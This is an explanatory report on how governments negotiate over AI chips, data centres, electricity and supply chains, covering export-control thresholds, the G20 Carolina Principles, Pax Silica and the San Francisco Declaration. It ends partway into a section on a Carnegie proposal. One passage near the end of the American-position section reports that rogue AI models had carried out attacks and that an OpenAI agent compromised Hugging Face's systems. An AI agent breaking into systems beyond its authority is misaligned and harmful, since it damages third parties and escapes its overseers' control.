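# AI infrastructure in international policy: how governments negotiate over compute, energy and networks

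## What AI infrastructure is and where governments discuss it

AI infrastructure is the equipment that artificial intelligence systems run on, the buildings that house it, the electricity that powers it and the cables that connect it to users. *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (World Economic Forum, 2026) divides it into computing, storage and connectivity, and lists what a country needs to build any of them, including energy, water, land and hardware. Private companies own most AI infrastructure, but governments negotiate over it because a handful of firms make the chips, a single large site can use as much electricity as a city, and most countries have little of this infrastructure within their borders.

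### One request, from cable to power station

Suppose someone in Tokyo types a hundred-word question into a chatbot that runs on machines in Texas. The phone sends the text by radio to a nearby mast, and fibre-optic cables carry it under the streets, across the floor of the Pacific and overland to the data centre. These masts and cables are the network. Light in fibre covers the 10,000 kilometres in about 50 milliseconds, and the model then needs something like ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. Because travel time is such a small part of the wait, *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks distance from users far below power supply among the factors that decide where companies build. Distance matters more for driverless cars and some games. This matters greatly for diplomacy because a country can depend on computing on another continent,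 and can lose access to it through a decision made there.

A data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, with the power and cooling to keep them running. In a data centre built for AI, the chips sit in racks just over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips.

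An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. "Compute" is the industry's word for the processing power these chips supply, and by extension for the chips themselves. Few companies can make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production.

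The chips now run the model on the question from Tokyo, a step that engineers call inference. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that this takes roughly 100 trillion calculations and about 0.6 watt-hours, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave oven uses more in ten seconds. The estimate is for a short question to a free chatbot, and AI agents that work through long tasks use substantially more.

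Electricity reaches the site through a grid connection, the high-voltage line and substation that link the site to the public supply. Because utilities can take years to provide one, many developers install gas turbines on their own land. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, starts with power from on-site gas turbines and adds a grid connection as it grows.

### The units, and a worked conversion

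Engineers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications, and rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Training a leading model, which means fitting it to data before anyone uses it, takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky. Legislators use such totals as compute thresholds, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

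US export law rates chips rather than training runs. It uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The doubling is there because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the same chip runs about twice as fast, so its TPP barely changes. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating much by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

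The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, set the threshold for its upper class of controlled data-centre chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a second threshold at 21,000. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse applications to sell China chips below this second threshold, such as Nvidia's H200. The revision allowed case-by-case review if the chip's memory bandwidth was also below a cap and the exporter met a list of conditions.

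Megawatts measure the power a site can draw at one moment, and terawatt-hours measure the electricity it consumes over time. A site that drew a constant 100 megawatts for a year would consume about 0.88 terawatt-hours. The World Economic Forum cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That equals a constant draw of about 47,000 megawatts.

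To get from chips to megawatts, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the rated power of each, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so for a site with 100,000 of them:

100,000 chips × 1,000 watts × 2.5 = 250 megawatts

The rule of thumb gives roughly the right power capacity for a real site, Abilene. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that the site was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity. The rule is inexact because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at once and takes its multiplier from one type of server. Applied to all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, it gives about 30,000 megawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State.

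### Where the computing is and who owns it

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has risen from 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the same data. China's share was 18% by number of chips, so its chips are on average much weaker.

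Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5% in 2025 and know of no major AI site in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Britain, Germany and Japan, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The International Telecommunication Union's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites Oxford researchers who found data centres fit for advanced AI development in only 32 countries.

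Ownership is even more concentrated. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres worldwide, and most of them rent out computing to others. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

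The 5% ownership estimate is lower than the 10% for chips located in China because analysts count different things. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, tried to include both and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by peak speed and ignores differences in memory and software. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, 2.8 million is about 14%. ChinaTalk considers its figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A negotiator could cite 5%, 10% or 14% for China in good faith, and the choice would affect how well export controls appear to be working.

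These figures do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that it tracks only ownership, and that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

### The forums and their powers

No international body has authority over AI chips or data centres. Governments discuss them at meetings they set up for other purposes and at one series of meetings they created for AI.

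That series of AI summits began in November 2023, when Britain invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park. The summits have no charter, permanent secretariat or fixed membership; each host chooses the guests and the agenda. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union supported a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a second declaration, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. A larger group of ministers also issued a statement, which China did not join.

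France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, which widened the agenda to investment, public-interest AI and energy use. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, much of it for data centres. About 60 signatories, including China and India, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President Vance warned the meeting against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The next summit produced the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026.

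Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that these meetings, like the parallel work in the G7 and the United Nations, focused on safety and regulatory standards and barely addressed who can produce AI at all. This criticism is fair for Bletchley and Seoul but less so for Paris, where infrastructure was on the agenda, although the signatories made no specific commitments on it.

The G7 and the G20 are informal groups whose chair rotates each year. The G7 brings together seven rich democracies and the European Union. Its members agree fairly easily and can then align their national laws. In 2023 their Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The G20 adds China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others, along with the African Union. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a sentence in the leaders' statement. Any wording on chips or energy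 that remains has the agreement of both the United States and China, but it is usually general.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which gives countries without data centres more influence there than they have elsewhere. The Assembly's resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations. In 2024 it adopted one on safe and trustworthy AI, drafted by the United States, and another from China on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Assembly can also create institutions, and in August 2025 it set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

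The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, are a treaty that binds governments in how they use radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The ITU's technical standards for networks are voluntary unless a state writes them into law. Its mandate does not cover chips or electricity.

Climate conferences are also based on treaties. The parties to the UN climate convention meet every year and decide by consensus because they have never adopted a rule on voting. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party must submit a national climate plan but chooses its content, and national emissions totals include data centres without showing them separately. Conference hosts also collect signatures for side declarations, such as the one on "green digital action" at Baku in 2024. These declarations are not binding and are not part of the negotiated outcome.

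Finally, plurilateral coalitions are groups of selected states, ranging from treaty organisations to loose partnerships such as Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. A coalition's influence depends on what its members control. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States in tightening export rules on chipmaking machines. The three governments acted under their own laws, and together they affected China's chip industry more than any declaration had. The usual objection to coalitions is that countries outside them have no say in their decisions.

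### What a declaration commits a state to

Most of these meetings end in a non-binding declaration of political intentions. The host normally writes the first draft and sends it to the other governments, whose officials propose changes and put square brackets around words they dispute. They remove the brackets over weeks of calls, often by choosing vaguer words. The host may then circulate a final version under a silence procedure, which treats the text as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. If a consensus body fails to agree, the chair can publish a summary in the chair's own name. At an AI summit, the host can publish the text anyway with a list of the states that support it, as France did.

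A treaty differs from such a text in that its parties intend to be bound under international law. Lawyers look for that intention in the wording. Treaty drafters write that parties "shall" do something, while drafters of declarations prefer "should", "intend to" or "will work towards".

"Endorse" is the strongest verb in common use in declarations. A government that endorses a set of principles for reporting data-centre electricity use has adopted them as its own policy. No court will enforce them, but other governments, journalists and its own parliament can hold it to them. A government that "recognises" that data centres need more and more electricity accepts a fact or a concern without promising to act on it. Delegates still argue over the word, because a fact that everyone has recognised becomes the premise for next year's proposal.

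To "take note of" something commits a state to even less. The General Assembly ruled in its decision 55/488 of 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Such weak wording can still keep a proposal alive until it has enough support. The best-known example is the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, which took note of an accord negotiated by the major emitters after a few governments blocked its adoption. Well over a hundred countries later associated themselves with the accord individually, and in 2010 the parties brought much of its content into formal decisions.

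### Six positions

Governments bring six positions on AI infrastructure to these meetings, and many hold more than one. The current US administration and much of the industry want companies to build as fast as they can, and see most new rules as a source of delay. The United States and some allies also want to secure the supply of chips, minerals and equipment among partners they trust. Many developing countries ask those who have compute to share it, arguing that a country without it can only consume what others make. Advocates of compute sovereignty, in Europe, India, the Gulf and elsewhere, want each state to be able to obtain and control the computing it depends on without another state's permission. Environmental ministries and campaigners want to require data centres to disclose, and then limit, their electricity use, water use and emissions. A smaller group, so far more researchers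 and campaigners than governments, wants an international limit on the computing anyone may use for AI, because it expects larger systems to be more dangerous.

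## The case for building fast with few rules

The US government and most large AI companies argue that AI is basic infrastructure, like electricity, and that countries that install it late will grow more slowly than those that install it early. They also argue that a new AI regulator would delay data centres, which already take years to build, and that any further delay reduces output. They conclude that governments should use existing laws and agencies, and write new rules only for problems that those cannot handle.

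### Which steps can be tested

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, compared AI with electricity, water, roads and the internet when he spoke to G20 ministers. CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centers, but split on risk* reports that he said the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind. So far there are only forecasts of whether AI will raise productivity as widely as electricity did.

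The history of electricity partly supports the argument. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let town councils buy out private suppliers after 21 years. Historians often blame it for scaring off early investors, and Parliament doubled the period to 42 years in 1888. But regulation of electricity also began early. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to oversee electric utilities in 1907, when most American homes still had no electricity.

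The cost of delay depends on the size of the gain, the length of the delay and the share of the gain that a rule actually holds back. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, told the ministers that AI would enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Zuckerberg, Musk make plea at G-20 for more AI data centres* (2026). If Musk is right and a rule postpones the whole gain by six months, the world forgoes at least $10 trillion. If the rule affects only a tenth of AI's uses, the loss is at least $1 trillion. The rule costs nothing if a data centre would have spent those six months waiting for a grid connection anyway.

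A rule that loses $1 trillion may still be worth having. On a simple expected-value calculation, it would break even by lowering the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, though nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, quotes Huang's advice to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". In effect, this treats the probability as zero until something happens. Musk's trillions are also hypothetical, so anyone who counts them but ignores forecast harms needs a reason. The best reason is probably that early harms will be small enough to learn from, and much of the disagreement about risk depends on whether that is true.

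The claim that regulators slow construction is weaker than it looks, because it treats rules about buildings and rules about AI models as the same thing. Permits and environmental reviews can delay a site. A regulator that tests models before release does not issue building permits, and could slow construction only indirectly, by making investors expect less revenue. *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to build AI infrastructure* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Huang credited American regulation and energy policy for nearly $1 trillion of investment in the country's infrastructure in 2026. The newspaper attributes the whole sum to Nvidia, but it seems too large for one company and is more likely the industry's total. The United States also has the largest cloud companies and deep capital markets, so the total cannot show how much its light regulation contributed.

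Other parts of the case are value judgements. Musk said that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Huang thinks companies rather than public officials should be responsible for safety. Better data on growth would not settle either point, or how to weigh cheaper AI for everyone against higher electricity bills for people living near a data centre.

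### The meeting at Chapel Hill

The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026 and has used it to cut the agenda. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* lists climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability among the topics the United States dropped. The three remaining themes are deregulation, energy supply and new technology. This leaves governments little room in the G20 this year to discuss the emissions of data centres or poorer countries' access to them.

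Technology ministers met on 1 and 2 September at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill. Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hosted the meeting. They had the heads of American AI companies speak to the ministers, some by video and others in conversation with Lutnick on stage. Between 100 and 200 people protested outside.

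Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk spoke mostly about shortages that AI regulators did not cause. Zuckerberg said the build-out would need hundreds of thousands of skilled tradespeople, perhaps millions, and that Meta could not find enough for its own sites. Musk predicted a significant power shortfall in 2027 and said China had the advantage in electricity. According to Rozen, in *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, Musk urged leaders outside China to develop new energy sources for data centres. He also accused the European Union of making new things illegal by default, in front of its technology commissioner and the French, German and Italian ministers, but conceded that such rules slow innovation rather than stop it.

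Huang wanted every country to build. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected some governments to build data centres and others to rent them abroad because they did not want them at home, and he thought both were fine. But he said that using AI was "non-negotiable" for every country. He also expected the world as a whole to need far more data centres, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI would otherwise become expensive even with great gains in efficiency.

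The difference fits what the two companies sell. Nvidia gains a customer when a government decides to build, while OpenAI can sell access to its models wherever they run. In the reported remarks, neither man dwelt on the risk that a country that rents could be cut off. Altman had shown more interest in public ownership in November 2025. *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) quotes his post saying it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure if they also kept the profits.

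Altman and Huang disagreed more sharply about risk. Huang warned ministers against talking about AI with fear and uncertainty. Altman told them that "worry is warranted" and compared AI safety with the fire precautions that cities adopted after great fires. In an interview reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he confirmed that the US administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under a voluntary arrangement, and said that work with government safety institutes would matter more as models improved. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI had gone further in May by supporting a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. The industry therefore agreed on building and adoption, but not on whether governments should create new institutions.

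### The Carolina Principles

The ministers adopted a statement and two accompanying texts. The main one, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), has 24 clauses in three parts and covers emerging technologies in general. Its preamble calls for applying the principles flexibly and respecting national circumstances. The ministers "support" the principles, and each list of clauses opens with "We aim to", so no government has promised a particular law or sum of money.

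The seven clauses of Part I, on research, favour funding basic science in ways that attract private money, mixing public and private finance, and supporting research and data infrastructure. They also favour cutting grant paperwork, consulting companies and universities on priorities, moving publicly funded inventions to market, and preserving the results of abandoned projects for others to use.

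Part II, on testing and commercialisation, has eight clauses. The first supports regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator suspends selected rules. The next three cover payment by results, real-world test sites, and the use of trial data in writing regulation. The fifth supports faster permits, but only for pilot and demonstration projects, which would not normally include a commercial data centre. The last three propose guidelines for early adopters, government purchasing that creates early markets, and services that introduce researchers to companies.

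The clauses on regulation are in Part III, and most of them carry a qualification.

| Clause | What ministers aim to do | Qualification in the text |
|---|---|---|
| III.1 | Apply existing sector rules to new technologies | "where appropriate" |
| III.2 | Focus new regulation on novel matters and avoid duplicating protections | Existing law must be unable to address the matter adequately |
| III.3 | Rely on existing law for clarity, then keep the chosen route stable | "where possible"; regulators get flexibility where the law fits badly |
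| III.4 | Promote standards that set outcomes and leave the method open | Risks and opportunities should inform them "where appropriate" |
| III.5 | Update rules that no longer suit the technology in use | Capabilities or evidence must show the mismatch |
| III.6 | Consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption | "among other factors" |
| III.7 | Support secure and interoperable enabling infrastructure | None |
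| III.8 | Build trust through digital literacy and technical training | None |
| III.9 | Promote cooperation, shared knowledge and technology partnerships | "voluntary" |

Clause III.1 refers to sector rules, such as those a medical regulator applies to diagnostic software or a bank supervisor applies to automated lending. Clause III.2 leaves room for new law. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports Kratsios's example of commercial drones, which needed new regulation because nobody had written aviation rules with large-scale deliveries in mind. The European Union could plausibly argue that its AI Act fills a similar gap.

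Clause III.6 of an agreed G20 text refers to the losses caused by delay, which is a gain for the American position. Officials weighing a rule should count what people lose while they wait for a product. However, the clause gives no method for counting these losses, and it covers adopting technology rather than building data centres.

The published principles state a preference for existing frameworks, but no clause tells governments to avoid new regulatory bodies, so a government could set up an AI agency and still claim to follow them. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press for members to avoid such bodies, and The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) pointed out that a country without one would have nobody to write AI rules. Eastland's report for Bloomberg afterwards described the principles as calling on members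 to avoid new bodies, which goes further than the published text.

The texts also contain little about infrastructure, and none of them mentions data centres or electricity. The G20's AI Prosperity Objectives (2026), which are mainly about skills, affirm the value of investing in computing resources. In the G20's ministerial statement (2026), members seek to address "overly burdensome permitting processes" and unnecessary data localisation mandates (laws that require companies to keep data inside a country). This passage comes closest to what the executives wanted, but it is about supply chain barriers generally.

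All the participating members endorsed the package, including China and Russia. Lutnick's "all 20 countries" did not mean the group's full membership, because South Africa had stepped back from G20 activities in January after President Trump said he would not invite it, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). Getting the United States and China to back one text on technology policy was still an achievement, though it required little of Beijing. The principles are non-binding, uphold each member's sovereignty over its own rules, and leave American chip export controls in place. Lutnick said the same day that he saw no reason to ease those controls.

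As of early December 2026, leaders were due to consider formally adopting the principles at Trump's Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Approval was likely, but not certain, because China had withheld support from four paragraphs of the finance ministers' statement earlier in the year.

### The American strategy behind the position

At home, the policy is based on the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its three parts are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. For infrastructure, it proposes quicker environmental reviews, the use of federal land and a larger electricity supply. The same day, the president issued an executive order telling agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts.

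A second order that day required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI as complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and federal agencies can help buyers finance them. Two weeks later, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told Asian and Pacific governments that the United States meant to lead in AI and be the "global partner of choice". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he also offered finance through the World Bank and two American agencies, and a corps of volunteer technicians, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

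Exports and deregulation support each other. A company can sell the same package in many countries if their rules are few and similar, and a buyer that has trained its staff on American systems will find it costly to switch. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that competition from China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries within the American technology ecosystem. These American interests give ministers a reason to check the growth argument themselves, though it may be correct.

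The administration has also sought signatures outside the G20. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica event. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National, an Emirati newspaper.

That same month the Commerce Department made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, because it feared that the models could fall into the wrong hands. The temporary ban applied even to citizens of close allies. A State Department representative told The National that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible. The administration also licenses chip exports and has threatened to tax overseas data centres. It wants few rules on what companies build in America and few foreign rules on American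 products, but reserves the right to restrict what leaves the country.

The US government has not settled its own institutions for AI either. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. During the Chapel Hill meeting, Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported tensions between the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office.

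### What other ministers held back

Chris McDonald, Britain's science and technology minister, accepted the opportunity that the executives described but told AFP that people who run companies have "a different set of responsibilities to people running countries". He said Britain wanted both faster AI and public trust, and that neglecting either would cause trouble. He noted that British projects had not met the opposition now facing American ones, but warned that this could change, as it had for hydrogen and fracking.

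This objection is consistent with the goal of speed, because a government that skips consultation may end up building more slowly if residents can block a data centre. Canada's delegation likewise planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Clause III.8 partly addresses these concerns, but it proposes to build trust by teaching people about technology, which will not do much to reduce their electricity bills.

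Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, was more worried about the models themselves. She said after the meeting that recent attacks by rogue AI models required governments to prepare together. The American reply is that existing law covers most harms, that clause III.2 allows rules for the rest, and that companies know their own systems best. Huang's version had become harder to defend by September, because that summer an OpenAI agent had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that is actual harm by any ordinary standard.

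## The case for securing the supply chain among trusted partners

Companies can build data centres quickly only if they can buy chips, metals and electrical equipment, and a few countries supply most of these. Some governments therefore treat compute, minerals and energy as strategic assets, as earlier governments treated oil. They argue that a state that depends on a rival for any of them gives that rival leverage. Because no single country has everything an AI industry needs, they also argue that friendly states should pool what they have and keep it out of rivals' control.

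Securing the supply chain among trusted partners costs money even in years without a supply disruption. Paying an Australian refinery more than a Chinese one charges is a kind of insurance, and it makes sense only if the rival might cut off supplies and a replacement would take years to build. Rare earths are the best evidence on both points.

### China's hold on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, for instance in the magnets of hard drives and cooling fans. Many countries have the ores, but few companies outside China can separate the metals, a process that takes a long series of chemical baths and leaves toxic waste. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* puts China's share of world supply at 60% and describes its position in refining as a near-monopoly. Mother Jones' *Tech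 Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) puts China's share of refining at about 80% and its share of lithium-ion battery production at 70%. Many data centres use these batteries for backup power.

In 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan then financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and looked for substitutes. Over the next decade it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90% to around 60%. Diversification worked, but Japan, a rich and determined country, was still buying most of its supply from China after ten years.

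In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers halted production within weeks. China announced wider rules in October, then suspended them when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce at the end of the month. In November 2026, days before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, Business Today reported that the United States had accused China of breaking the truce. American officials were also pressing China to export more rare earths to the United States and to allies such as Japan.

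China can therefore use minerals as a bargaining tool, and has done so. The United States uses chips in the same way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who call chips "the one and only physical basis" for AI development. Each government controls something the other cannot quickly replace, which probably helped produce the truce. If the United States no longer needed Chinese minerals, Beijing would lose its best means of getting chip controls relaxed and would have one less reason to show restraint.

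### How Pax Silica grew

The main attempt to act on this argument is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories to the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some accounts give a higher number, probably because other governments took part without signing.

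The declaration is non-binding. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reported that the signatories intended to seek joint ventures and shared investments, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". They also wanted trusted suppliers for everything from fibre-optic cables and data centres to AI models. Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, told reporters more bluntly that month that he wanted a competitive edge "so steep, so insurmountable" that no adversary or competitor could scale it, according to Mother Jones.

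Qatar became the eighth signatory of Pax Silica on 12 January 2026, MeriTalk reported, and India signed in February on the last day of the New Delhi AI summit. The European Commission signed for the European Union on 25 June. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members that day, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and Norway. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, separate from the 35 countries that backed the statement on AI opportunity.

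Members tend to qualify by what they can supply. In the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, Japan and South Korea bring chip manufacturing, Israel and Britain bring chip design, and Australia has mineral reserves. India offers engineers and a growing mineral-processing industry. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and large state investment funds, Singapore is a hub for networks and American technology firms, and Sweden makes 5G equipment. In return, signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. India, Singapore and the Emirates welcomed the change, having resented their second-tier status under a chip export rule that Washington has since withdrawn.

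The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, at first took part without signing, but The National listed it as a member in June. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is a larger gap, as the Atlantic Council describes it as a partner that has not signed. Taiwan's exposure to China is the greatest danger to the chip supply, and a declaration among other countries does little to reduce it.

### The Philippine zone and the Panama scheme

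The most advanced project is a planned industrial zone of 4,000 acres (1,620 hectares) at New Clark City, about 70 miles north of Manila. It would house chip and electronics manufacturing, data-centre technology and logistics, near large deposits of nickel, cobalt and copper. The Philippines sells most of its nickel as unprocessed ore, much of it to China, so processing it locally could weaken China's position and earn the Philippines more from each tonne.

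The Philippine government is offering companies generous terms in exchange. According to Mother Jones, they could pay no tax for up to seven years and much less tax for up to 20 more, lease land for 99 years, and get permits faster. The American ambassador, Lee Lipton, predicted "endless jobs", but companies may let up to 90% of their workforce work remotely, so the number of local jobs is hard to predict.

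By mid-November 2026 the Philippines had not signed the framework agreement for the project, though its Board of Investments expected to sign by the end of the year, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents fear that the zone will displace farming and fishing communities and damage the environment. Indigenous groups joined a protest caravan in September.

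The other transport project is a customs scheme for Panama called "Pax Pass", which the State Department announced at the June summit. Officials cited the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, as a lesson in the risk of depending on one passage. Chips usually travel by air, so the Panama route matters more for ores, transformers and other heavy goods.

### The San Francisco Declaration

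On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founding signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No European Union member state signed. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* cites a Financial Times report that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

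The text, which Tulsa Today published in full, uses the term "super intelligence", with a footnote allowing for participants that use the term "AI". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that Trump had renamed artificial intelligence by executive order.

The signatories agreed on two definitions. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. To qualify, an item must also meet one of three tests:

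- Its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage.
- The same events would give them undue economic leverage over the participants.
- Its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security.

The test of economic leverage is the broadest. A method for refining gallium might have no secret military use, yet a rival could use it to help corner a market. The signatories did not define "hostile actors", list any items or appoint anyone to decide doubtful cases. Nvidia's H200 chip would surely count as sensitive, but the US government is still willing to consider licences for selling it to China.

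Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems underpinning AI supply chains on which the participants' security, economies and essential services depend. The examples are ports, terminals, transport, communications and logistics networks, the energy and computer systems that keep these running, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The harms include disruption, hostile control and exposure of data. The general wording covers data centres and chip factories without naming them. Ports come first in the list, which fits American worries about Chinese port operators. A Shanghai company opened a container terminal at Haifa in 2021, and Israel cannot tell from the definition whether that counts as hostile control.

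Most of the declaration consists of shared beliefs. The one new action is a resolve to set up working groups, and the list of five comes from the accompanying American announcement. They would cover:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- AI adoption in key sectors;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

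The signatories attached no budget, deadline, secretariat or penalty to the text. They affirmed that safeguarding is "a shared endeavor" and that cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" is important, so each country keeps its own export and investment laws. Business Today overstated the agreement when it reported that the text commits them to stronger safeguards against theft.

Common definitions of what is sensitive can still make it easier for officials to warn each other about suspicious buyers, and Helberg said the agreement would help members share information on where supply chains need diversification. But the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 without such a text, because their governments were willing to change their own rules.

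### The Carnegie model and its proposed coalition

In a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a broader coalition of democracies. They begin with why companies choose one country over another, and estimate how much the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in each of ten countries.

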